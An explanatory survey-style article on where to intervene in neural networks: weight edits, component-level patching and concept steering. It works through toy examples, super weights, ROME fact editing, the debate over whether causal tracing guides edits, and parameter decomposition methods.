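# Choosing the level at which to intervene in a neural network: parameters, functions or latent concepts

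## What are the three levels at which a network can be changed?

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through a long series of simple steps, mostly multiplications and additions. The multipliers are its parameters, or weights. Training sets them, and the network then uses the same weights on every input. The network also computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which vary with the input. Large language models, the networks behind chat assistants, have billions of weights, none of them chosen by hand.

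Researchers often change something inside a neural network to learn how it arrives at an output or to make it behave differently. Such changes are a large part of the work in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by their internal workings. One option is to edit the weights. Another is to keep the weights and replace the output of some internal part while the network runs. A third is to find a concept that the activations represent, such as the language of a text or the harmfulness of a request, and strengthen or weaken it. The choice matters because interventions that have the same effect on one input can have different effects on others.

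### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and changing the inner parts of language models, write the rest as repeated addition. If x is the vector at some position when it enters a layer, then

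x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

and x_next goes on to the following layer. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds to it, and no layer wipes it clean. At any depth the stream is thus the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have contributed, so a researcher can ask how much each part contributed to the final prediction. (The equations leave out the normalisation steps of real transformers, which make the accounting less tidy.)

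The attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head scores the current token against the tokens before it, copies information from those with high scores and adds it at the current position. One pair of weight matrices determines the scores, and a second pair determines what information is copied and added. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward network) works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. Each number between the two matrices is the activation of one neuron, so a neuron has one set of weights for detecting a pattern in the stream and another for writing to the stream. Heads, MLP layers and neurons are the network's components, and a circuit is a subset of components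 and connections that a researcher claims carries out a given behaviour.

Most neurons do not stand for one thing, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. For example, three arrows in a flat plane, 120 degrees apart, can represent three concepts in two dimensions. The overlap causes interference, so a step of length 1 along the first arrow lowers the reading along each of the other two by a half. In a space of thousands of dimensions, the interference stays small because a very large number of directions can be nearly at right angles, and only a few concepts are active on any given input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate model that tries to disentangle these concepts by learning to rewrite activations as a sum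 of a few directions from a large learned set. Each such direction, with its strength on a given input, is an SAE latent.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions and that a vector is roughly the sum of the concepts in it. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two made-up vectors. If *dogs* is [2.0, −0.3] and *jump* is [0.6, 1.8], then *dogs jump* is [2.6, 1.5]. The paper also points out that addition ignores order, so *cats chase dogs* and *dogs chase cats* would get the same vector. It proposes binding each word to a role, such as subject or object, before summing. The concept in a concept-level intervention can therefore be more structured than the presence of a topic.

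### What counts as an intervention

To intervene is to set some quantity to a value it would not have had and let the rest of the network run as usual. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, states this with a small network of three equations, one for each of two hidden layers and one for the output:

H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2)

An intervention replaces one or more of these equations and keeps the others. Setting a neuron to zero replaces the equation for one coordinate of H2 with a constant. A researcher may also replace what a group of neurons computes with a different formula, or copy in a value from a run on another input. Nothing inside the network is random, so the input and the intervention together determine every later activation.

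Changing a network differs from reading information off it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Position*, where they ask interpretability researchers to state their claims in causal terms. A simple classifier may be able to tell from the activations at some layer whether the model is about to refuse a request. This would show that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not whether the layer helps produce refusals, because something earlier might drive both the activations and the refusal. Changing the activations and measuring the refusal rate tests whether the layer has that effect, at least for the prompts used.

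Interventions in this sense can take place at three levels.

- A **parameter-level intervention** is a change to the weights. It acts on every later input.
- A **function-level intervention** is a change to what one component, connection or circuit computes or passes on, with the other weights left alone. "Function" here means the computation that a component or circuit performs, such as what an attention head gives out for what it takes in. It does not mean the overall behaviour of the network, which all three levels can alter.
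- A **concept-level intervention** is a change to the value of a human-describable variable represented in the activations, usually along a direction or in a subspace (a set of directions).

McCoy and colleagues give an example of the last. They run a network on a sentence in which a clever doctor helps a lawyer, then edit the internal representation to move *clever* from the subject adjective role to the object adjective role. The input and weights stay the same, but the network behaves as if the sentence had been about a doctor and a clever lawyer.

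### One small network, three changes

The differences are easiest to see where all the arithmetic is visible. Take a network with two inputs, a and b, two hidden units and one output:

h1 = a + b

h2 = a − b

y = h1 + h2

All the weights are 1 except the one from b to h2, which is −1. For the input (a, b) = (2, 1) the hidden units are 3 and 1, and y is 4. Suppose somebody wants y to be 2 instead.

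At the parameter level, one can change the weight from a to h1 from 1 to 0. Then h1 = b = 1, and y = 1 + 1 = 2. At the function level, one can fix h1 at 1, whatever its inputs, which also gives y = 1 + 1 = 2. At the concept level, one can set the concept a to 1 while keeping b at 1. Neither hidden unit represents a or b alone, but the pair determines both, since a = (h1 + h2)/2 and b = (h1 − h2)/2. The change therefore requires setting h1 to 2 and h2 to 0, and y is again 2.

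On this input, the first two interventions are indistinguishable from the hidden layer onwards, since both leave h1 and h2 at 1. Telling them apart requires a second input. The results for (5, 2) are as follows.

| Intervention | h1, h2 | y | a as read from h1, h2 | b as read from h1, h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7, 3 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Weight from a to h1 set to 0 | 2, 3 | 5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| h1 fixed at 1 | 1, 3 | 4 | 2 | −1 |
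| a set to 1, b kept | 3, −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The original network computes y = 2a, because b cancels. Removing the weight gives y = a, which halves the output on every input. Fixing h1 gives y = 1 + a − b, so the output now depends on b. Setting the concept gives y = 2 for every input.

Only the concept-level change leaves the readout of b at 2. The damage to b does not affect y, because nothing downstream uses b. If the network had a second output, z = h1 − h2, its value on this input should be 4, but the weight edit would make it −1 and fixing the unit would make it −2. Such an unintended change in behaviour is called an off-target effect.

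Which of the three changes is best depends on the aim. Only the concept-level change makes the network act as though a were 1 on both inputs. The weight edit permanently halves the network's response to a. Finding out what h1 contributes requires changing h1 without also changing h2.

The example also makes the concept-level change look easier than it often is, for two reasons. First, the definition of the network gives the formulas for a and b, whereas in a trained network somebody has to find them. Second, the directions for the two concepts are at right angles, so moving h1 and h2 by equal amounts changes only a, and moving them by opposite amounts changes only b. Three concepts in the same two units could not all be changed independently in this way.

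Setting a concept overrides the value the input gave it, but many concept-level methods only add to that value. A steering vector, for example, is a fixed vector that a researcher adds to the activations to strengthen or weaken a concept. Here the vector (−1, −1) would lower a by 1. On (2, 1) it gives y = 2, as the other interventions do. On (5, 2) it gives y = 8, because a falls from 5 to 4.

### Which unit to intervene on

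Before intervening on a transformer, a researcher must choose which part of it to change. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) organised the field around this choice. In the theory of causation, a mediator lies between a cause and its effect and passes the influence on. In a network, it can be any internal quantity between input and output. Earlier surveys had sorted studies by method, which hid the fact that different methods often work on the same units and share the same weaknesses. The journal version appeared in *Computational Linguistics* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026).

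They measure a unit's importance by its indirect effect, which is some score of the output on a normal run minus the same score when the experimenter sets the unit to another value. In the small network, with y as the score, fixing h1 at 1 has an indirect effect of 2 on the input (2, 1) and 6 on (5, 2). Fixing h1 at 0 instead gives effects of 3 and 7. Importance in this sense depends on the unit, the input and the replacement value, so saying only that a component "matters" leaves out the input and the replacement value.

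The survey compares units on three considerations, the first of which is granularity. Mueller and colleagues count every coordinate of an activation vector as a neuron, so a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers has 32 layer outputs and about 131,000 neurons at those outputs. One can test each of these individually, but testing every set of neurons is infeasible because the number of possible sets doubles with each added neuron. There are infinitely many directions, so an exhaustive search of them is impossible. Coarse units are easy to search and cover a lot, but changing one affects many things at once. Fine units are more selective but harder to find.

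Units also differ in whether they are causal bottlenecks, meaning points through which all the information must pass. The full output of a layer is a bottleneck. If a researcher replaces it with the output that the same layer had on another input, the network produces the answer to that other input. The same holds for h1 and h2 together, so copying in 7 and 3 makes y equal 10. Such a swap is sure to work because it amounts to changing the input, and the researcher learns very little from it. A single attention head or neuron is not a bottleneck, because the residual stream carries other information past it. Mueller and colleagues note that when a researcher disables one attention head, others sometimes compensate, which does not happen in the small network. The measured effect then understates what the head normally does.

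The survey's last consideration is whether the unit is native to the model or learned on top of it. Neurons, heads and layers are native. A direction that mixes many neurons needs a coefficient for each, and the network does not supply a list of directions with their meanings, so the coefficients have to come from a separate procedure, such as a classifier trained on labelled examples or an SAE. According to the survey, this puts faithfulness at risk, meaning the degree to which an explanation is true to the original model. A learned direction varies with the training set-up and with chance, and can in principle pick up a concept that the network itself did not have, whereas native units are part of the computation by definition. Native units can still be hard to interpret, because attention heads, like neurons, nearly always serve several purposes.

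The survey's table of mediators omits weights because a mediator passes on the influence of the input, so it has to vary with the input, and a weight does not. Weight editing is therefore hard to compare with interventions on mediators, since the literature on mediators measures effects on particular inputs, while an edit to the weights applies to all inputs.

### The borders between the levels

Joshi and colleagues include weights among the objects that can be intervened on. They write every intervention as do(v = v′), meaning "set v to v′", where v may be an input, an activation, a representation or the parameters. They use a separate symbol for changes that shift a quantity without fixing its value, such as steering, scaling and fine-tuning. Their table of intervenable objects sorts well-known methods as follows.

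| Object | Examples in the table of Joshi and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Altered prompts, jailbreak suffixes |
| Activations | Activation patching (copying an activation from one run into another), ablation (removing a part's contribution) |
| Representations | Steering with SAE latents, interchange interventions (swapping the value of a hypothesised variable between runs) |
| Parameters | ROME and MEMIT (methods for editing facts in the weights), LoRA (training a small correction to a weight matrix), ReFT-r1 |

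Apart from the inputs, the rows of the table roughly match the function, concept and parameter levels. The table also shows that much of the sorting is convention.

Activations and representations are the same numbers in different coordinates. Joshi and colleagues define a representation as the result of applying a map, possibly learned, to the activations. In the small network, the activations are (h1, h2) and the representation is (a, b), and any change to one pair changes the other. Fixing h1 at 1 on the input (5, 2) could also be described as setting a to 2 and b to −1. This is a valid concept-level description, even though nobody would have set out to make that change. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that patching a single neuron is patching a subspace that lies along that neuron's axis. An intervention is concept-level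 when somebody chose the axis because it carries a meaning.

ReFT-r1 is harder to classify. It belongs to a family of methods that train an edit to the activations, with the same kind of objective as ordinary fine-tuning. Joshi and colleagues classify it as a parameter method, while *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) groups the ReFT family with activation steering. Both classifications are reasonable, since the method learns new parameters and uses them to alter activations. Even plain steering is hard to separate from changing parameters, because adding the same vector on every input is equivalent to changing a bias (a weight that the network adds instead of multiplying by). Xu, Wu and colleagues observe this in *Why Steering Works* (2026), where they write weight edits and steering in a single formula.

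Joshi and colleagues count four uses of the word "feature" in mechanistic interpretability alone: a neuron, a direction, an element of an SAE's learned set, and a node in a circuit. So two papers that both report an intervention on a feature may have intervened at different levels.

The levels are still not interchangeable. The weight edit in the small network can be described as a change to activations, since it subtracts a from h1, but the amount it subtracts depends on the input, whereas a steering vector adds the same amount for every input. However the interventions are labeled, the resulting functions y = a, y = 1 + a − b and y = 2 are different.

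### The trade-off

Mueller and colleagues conclude that some units align better with the concepts people care about, while others are more faithful to what the model computes. They expect learned directions to be more readable and more selective than neurons or heads, but less faithful. Their survey gives the example of a transformer trained on the board game Othello. Researchers found that it represents the board as "my pieces" and "the opponent's pieces", so its representation of a given piece switches every turn. Earlier work had supposed that it tracked black and white pieces, which are sensible concepts but not the variables the network uses.

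A concept-level intervention is attractive because it changes a variable that has a meaning, and that meaning may stay stable when the wording of the input, or the model itself, changes. The concern is completeness, the degree to which the variable accounts for all the routes by which the network produces a behaviour. In the small network, the concept a was complete because the output depended on a alone and every route to it ran through h1 and h2. A single direction at one layer of a transformer is not guaranteed to be complete, since the network may reach the same behaviour along paths that the direction does not affect.

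## What happens when weights are edited directly?

An edit to the weights applies to every later input, but many weights can be removed with little effect. Engineers often make models smaller by pruning them, which means setting some weights to zero. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites earlier work that removed 30–50% of the weights of pretrained transformers without retraining. Performance collapsed quickly beyond a certain threshold.

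The spare weights are unevenly spread. In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) had a language-model agent choose which MLP neurons to remove from a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. On differential equations, removing 12.5–15% of the neurons lowered BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the notation of an answer matches a reference, by at most 0.01. Removing an equal share from every layer failed the same quality requirement at every share they tried. BLEU can miss damage, though, and removing the agent's largest selection also lowered the share of correct solutions.

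### Weights that a model cannot lose

A few weights matter far more than most. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one of Llama-7B's roughly seven billion weights to zero, and the model produced gibberish. The table gives its average accuracy on seven standard tasks and its perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. At a perplexity of 6, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

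| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.11 | 5.67 |
| One "super weight" set to zero | 35.14 | 1211.11 |
| The 7,000 largest other weights set to zero | 69.22 | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero, its large activation restored | 50.09 | 720.57 |

Without the super weight, the model still scored 39.6% on ARC-Easy, a four-choice science test where guessing gives about 25%. They describe this accuracy as guessing, which is a little strong.

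The super weight is in the second matrix of an early MLP. It multiplies an already large neuron activation, which produces an enormous value in one coordinate of the residual stream. This value keeps its size and position through the rest of the network, whatever the prompt. Removing the weight shrank the value by 75%. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the value at the layer where it first appears, the model recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. The value is therefore only part of what the weight contributes, though it is the most conspicuous part.

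Removing the weight shifts the model's predictions towards filler words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the weight, the most probable next word is "the", at 9.0%.

The spikes make such weights easy to find. An unusually large value at a matrix's input identifies the weight's column, and another at the output identifies its row. A single prompt reveals both. Yu and colleagues list between one and six super weights for each model they examined. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions did not change their positions.

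Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the listed weights in five models, and all five collapsed. Zeroing a single weight in Mistral-7B cut ARC-Easy accuracy from 80.3% to 25.6%. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A model can still pick the likeliest of four given answers after damage that ruins its free text, so a multiple-choice score alone can make a weight edit look safer than it is.

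They also report no effect in five other models, including three from the Llama 3 family, and conclude that the phenomenon is not universal. The evidence is too weak to support this conclusion, because they zeroed the largest weights in these models without looking for spikes, and a super weight is not always the largest weight, as Llama-7B shows.

Setting super weights to zero may have a different effect in mixture-of-experts models, which have many alternative MLPs in each layer, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. In a company blog post, *language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) set the candidate super weights to zero in several of these models, and only Qwen3-MoE lost coherence. Its three critical weights lie in experts that other researchers had already found to be indispensable. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language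 Models* reports that open mixture-of-experts models rely heavily on a very small number of such experts. Wesel suspects that most of these models don't depend on any one weight because they are trained to spread the load across experts, but has not tested this.

Subramanian and colleagues tried training the weights that matter most in OLMo-1B, which scores 60.65% on ARC-Easy before any further training.

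| Weights trained in OLMo-1B | ARC-Easy accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Top 100 super weight candidates | 25.30 |
| Top 4,096 candidates | 26.30 |
| 4,096 random weights in the same kind of matrix | 64.18 |
| LoRA on the attention matrices | 66.88 |

They explain the failure by proposing that super weights work as fixed amplifiers to which the rest of the network has adapted, so changing them alone leaves the two mismatched. The comparison with random weights rests on a single run. The removal test had confirmed only two weights in OLMo-1B as critical, so most of the candidates may be large without being critical. Still, the experiment gives a reason to doubt that the most important weights are the best ones to edit.

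### What an ordinary weight does

Changing one column of the second MLP matrix changes what one neuron writes to the residual stream whenever it is active. (Single columns are not the only way to divide up a weight matrix, and other divisions may be more meaningful.) Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DV-Lens*, predict how a column w affects the scores of the possible output tokens:

r = U J w

Here J is the sensitivity of the network's final vector to the module's output, averaged over a set of prompts, and U is the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores. Simpler methods leave out J and so ignore every layer between the module and the final vector. In tests with small changes on nine models, the predicted direction of the score change was right 98.0% of the time. Larger edits to the columns also shifted the probabilities of chosen tokens as predicted across 21 models.

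Knowing which words a column promotes is not enough to identify the computation it belongs to. Koltcov and colleagues' agent changed at most 0.0084% of the weights and raised BLEU on second-order equations by 24–32%. When they substituted the answers back into the equations, they found that the edited model was no better at solving them and had only started to write formulas in the style of the reference answers. The size of the edit alone could not have distinguished this change in style from an improvement in substance, because similarly sparse edits did improve the substance on a second task, sorting short comments by emotion. There, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.100 to between 0.396 and 0.451 on one set of unseen comments.

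### Writing a new fact into a matrix

Changing one thing a model has learned requires a more precise edit. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method for this called rank-one model editing, or ROME. ROME treats the second MLP matrix W as a memory. The neuron activations that enter W form a key vector k, and the output Wk is the value stored under that key. For the Space Needle, the key identifies the tower, and the value carries what the model has learned about it, including that it is in Seattle.

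Suppose W already stores many values under many keys. Put the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the columns of V. If W is the best fit in the least-squares sense, it minimises ‖WK − V‖² and satisfies

W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

The editor wants a new matrix W′ that fits the old pairs as well as possible but also satisfies W′k = v for one new pair. This is a standard constrained minimisation. With a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives

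W′ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ kᵀ

Subtract the earlier equation and write C for K Kᵀ. What remains is (W′ − W) C = Λ kᵀ, and therefore

W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Multiplying by k and using W′k = v then determines Λ:

Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀ C⁻¹ k)

The numerator is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value W currently returns. C is the uncentred covariance of the keys, up to a scale factor that cancels, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. The update is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one.

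The formula also gives the effect on any other key q:

W′q = Wq + Λ (kᵀ C⁻¹ q)

Every affected key therefore moves along the same direction Λ, by an amount that depends on its overlap with k.

A two-dimensional example shows this. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so W maps every key to itself, and let the edit map k = (1, 0) to v = (0, 1). Since Wk is (1, 0) and the denominator is 1, Λ is (−1, 1). The update has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so W′ has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

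| Key | Overlap with k | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit changes the first key's value as intended and leaves the second key's value unchanged. The third key overlaps with k by 0.6, so its value moves by 0.6 times Λ. If that key represented a different subject, this change would be an off-target effect.

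The covariance C determines which keys the edit affects most. Suppose C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), so the two coordinates of a key tend to have the same sign. The same calculation then gives W′ the rows (0, 0.5) and (1, 0.5). The key (0.6, 0.8), which is typical of such data, goes to (0.4, 1), a third as far as it moved before. But the less typical key (0, 1), which the earlier edit left unchanged, now goes to (0.5, 0.5). ROME reduces the change to kinds of key that are common in the text used to compute C by allowing more change to rarer ones.

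The formula requires k and v, which must be found separately. To obtain k, Meng and colleagues put the subject's name after about 50 short random texts and average the neuron activations at the last token of the name. To obtain v, they search for a vector that, when substituted for the MLP's output at that token, makes the model predict the new answer. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues the phrase "[subject] is a", to keep its description of the subject otherwise unchanged. Finding v is thus a function-level intervention, and the weight edit makes its result permanent.

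Such an edit leaves a recognisable trace in the weights because all rows of the update are multiples of one vector, as (−1, 0) and (1, 0) are in the small example. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this pattern to identify the edited layer.

### How far an edit reaches

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". An edit counts as effective if the model then finds the new answer more probable than the old one. The paraphrase score is the share of reworded prompts for which this also holds. The neighbourhood score is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer stays ahead. These are the results for GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights:

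| Method | Effective (%) | Paraphrase (%) | Neighbourhood (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning changes the fact but often the answers for similar subjects too. ROME largely avoids this. The scores are lenient, however, because the new answer only has to be more likely than the old one, and may still be unlikely. The paraphrases also keep the subject's exact name. Since the key comes from the last token of that name, a nickname or description might produce a different key and fail to trigger the edit.

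Editing one fact does not automatically change related facts. Meng and colleagues point out that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Some consequences do follow from an edit, but the model's output fills them in with made-up details. After the edit to Pierre Curie, the model generated text saying that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and had invented the first vaccine. Its text about Robert Millikan, another physicist, still described astronomy and astrophysics, much as it had before the edit.

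ROME edits one fact at a time, and its formula shows why a series of edits can go wrong. In the earlier small example, with C as the identity, (0.6, 0.8) now returns (0, 1.4). A second edit can restore its old value of (0.6, 0.8) by changing W′ to a matrix with rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.64, 0.52). But then (1, 0) returns (0.36, 0.64), so the second edit has undone about a third of the first. It has also moved the output for (0, 1), which had been correct, to (0.48, 0.52). With thousands of dimensions, far more keys can fit with little overlap, though keys for related subjects are likely to overlap more than keys for unrelated ones. MEMIT, a later method, spreads its updates over several layers and can insert thousands of facts.

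General ability is harder to judge from these tests. An automatic measure of fluency hardly changed after ROME edits. But when 15 volunteers compared ROME with a constrained form of fine-tuning, they found ROME's text more consistent with the new fact and somewhat less fluent. The models were also small by current standards, and some newer studies still use small ones. *CounterMoral* (2026), which applies ROME and other editing methods to moral judgments, runs its main experiments on GPT-2 XL and adds a limited test of ROME on Llama-2-7B.

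An edit can also change the model's output without removing the old fact. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) cites researchers who recovered the original answers to edited facts by rephrasing the prompts and by reading the answers out of the residual stream. This is a serious weakness if the aim was to remove dangerous knowledge, and it raises the question of where in the network an edit should go.

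### Does finding a fact help to edit it?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to choose where to edit. They ran GPT-2 XL on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. They then added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which on average lowered the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. They repeated the noisy run, restoring one recorded activation. If the probability of the right answer recovered, that activation carried information about the fact.

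"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" found that, across 1,000 facts, the middle layers stood out at the last token of the subject. Restoring the residual stream there at layer 15 raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring MLP outputs around that site raised it by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. ROME edits also worked best, on average, in the middle layers at that token, and the paper took this match as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

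In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits succeed most at the layers where tracing finds the fact, as they should if tracing shows where to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect of the MLPs at different depths, edited the fact with ROME at each of nine layers, and recorded how much of the possible rise in the new answer's probability each edit achieved.

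The tracing effect did not predict edit success. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Many facts also seemed to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, yet editing the normal layers worked.

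This may be partly because ROME achieved over 96% of the possible rise at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues also found no useful relation when they scored edits on paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, or when they used another dataset or GPT-2 XL. When they tried other editing problems, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. It helped most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer to a noisy prompt, a task very similar to causal tracing itself.

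They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Causal tracing would then show where the information travels during a normal run, not where an edit would be most effective. Some editors now skip the tracing step. *CounterMoral*, for example, applies ROME at the default layer of an editing library.

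Guo and colleagues agree that this kind of localisation does not help. They call it output tracing, because it ranks components only by their effect on the final answer. They instead divide factual recall into two steps. In the lookup step, some MLP layers add information about an athlete, such as their sport, to the residual stream at the athlete's name. In the extraction step, later components fetch that information and turn it into an answer. They expect output tracing to favour the extraction step, and recommend editing the lookup step.

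To find it, they trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, using a dataset of 1,567 athletes. They took the lookup layers to be those where the classifiers' accuracy rises steeply. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such classifiers, so they first identified the components that write the answer directly and then looked for the MLPs that most affect the answer through those components. This method still relies on effects on the output, but it separates them by the route they take through the network.

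They then fine-tuned only the selected components in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They trained the same number of weights whether they selected lookup layers, used output tracing or chose components at random, and they also trained the whole network for comparison. In one task, they trained the models to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. In another, they trained them to answer "golf" for every athlete in one sport. On CounterFact, they made 64 edits in four successive batches of 16.

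Besides testing with the prompt used for the edit, Guo and colleagues asked for the same facts as multiple-choice questions and checked for side effects with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They also retrained each edited model on the true answers to half of the changed facts, to see whether the other half came back. Edits to the lookup layers held up best under the multiple-choice format, resisted relearning better and had fewer side effects. Edits guided by output tracing, which had mostly changed the extraction step, often did no better than training the whole network and sometimes did worse.

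The two studies are compatible because they measure different kinds of success. Hase and colleagues mainly asked whether the model gives the new answer, and overriding the fact at almost any layer can make it do so. Guo and colleagues asked whether the model can still reach the old answer by another route. Suppose the residual stream still carries "basketball" after an athlete's name, but an edit to the extraction step makes the model complete "plays the sport of" with "golf". When given a multiple-choice question, the model may still retrieve "basketball" through components that the edit didn't change. Editing the lookup step instead changes what all later components receive. Where a fact is stored therefore seems to matter more for removing it than for overriding it.

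The editing methods also differed: one study mostly inserted single facts with ROME, while the other fine-tuned groups of components on many facts at once. These two experiments don't show how much ROME itself would gain from better localisation. The lookup method also depends on knowing what to look for. In the sports task, the researchers could choose which weights to edit only because they already had a concept, the athlete's sport, that they could track from layer to layer.

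## Can the weights be divided into parts that are meaningful to edit?

The editing methods described so far start from something the researcher already knows to look for, such as the Space Needle or an athlete's sport. Parameter decomposition instead starts from the weights, rewriting them as a sum of simple parts chosen so that the network needs only a few on any input. The researcher then finds out what each part does. If a part does only one thing, editing it should leave the network's other behavior unchanged.

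Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all the weights of a network as one long vector and look for smaller vectors that add up to it. They contend that a single one of these vectors implements a fact the network has learned, such as that the sky is blue, even though that knowledge may be scattered over many neurons in several layers. Removing this vector should change the output when the network uses the fact and leave it unchanged otherwise.

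Attribution-based parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into a sum of parts. Because this can be done in endless ways, the method imposes three requirements. The parts must add up to the original weights, the network must use as few of them as possible on each input, and each part must be as simple as possible. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each part matters for a given output. It then runs the network with only the highest-ranked parts and adjusts them until the output matches the original. In three toy networks whose mechanisms were known in advance, it recovered those mechanisms with small errors. One of the networks computed more functions than it had neurons, and another spread single functions over several layers. The method needs a lot of memory because every part is as large as the whole network.

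Stochastic parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey proposed later in 2025, takes less compute. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices, and a trained helper network predicts which of them an input requires. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted the method to transformers. They first decomposed a two-layer toy model that finds an earlier marker in a sequence and copies the token after it. The pieces reproduced the model's output almost exactly and formed the expected two-step circuit. However, the first layer's attention pattern differed noticeably from the original, so matching the output did not guarantee matching every internal step.

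Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small on just two sentences, which say that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and Tiger Woods plays golf. Of the 96 active pieces, a few in the first MLP layer responded only to one athlete's name. Suppressing these in the weights greatly reduced the probability of that athlete's sport and had little effect on the other's. The edit worked only from athlete to sport, and the model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. The edited pieces are also much earlier in the network than the middle layers that Meng and colleagues' tracing pointed to. Christensen and Smith also tried the suppression on 100 synthetic facts, but a decomposition fitted to two sentences can't show what else the same weights do.

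### How adversarial parameter decomposition works

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a whole small language model with a stricter method, adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix W as

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each product UVᵀ is a subcomponent. Given an input activation x, it computes the dot product V·x and outputs U scaled by that number, so V determines which input direction it responds to and U determines the direction of its output. A matrix may have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The matrix Δ contains whatever the subcomponents don't account for.

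Every subcomponent gets a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at every token position. A value of 0 means removing the subcomponent there should not affect the output, and 1 means it is necessary. A separate transformer predicts these values from the activations of all layers. It uses bidirectional attention, so its prediction for one token can depend on later ones. Based on its published dimensions, it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

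The method then tests these predictions by weakening subcomponents. Each one is multiplied by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays fully on. One with importance 0 can have any strength, and one with importance 0.4 can have any strength from 0.4 upwards. The network should give nearly the same output whatever the values of r.

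Requiring only that all the unimportant subcomponents can be removed together would be much easier, but it would allow decompositions that have nothing to do with how the network works. Take a layer with a single weight of 2, which computes 2x. Someone could split the weight into 2, 2 and −2, and call the first part important on even inputs, the second on odd inputs and the third on none. The parts add up to the original weight, and the one important part always gives the right answer by itself, even though the layer computes 2x for even and odd inputs alike. Partial masks reveal the error because, on an even input with the second part at half strength and the third off, the layer computes 2x + x = 3x instead of 2x.

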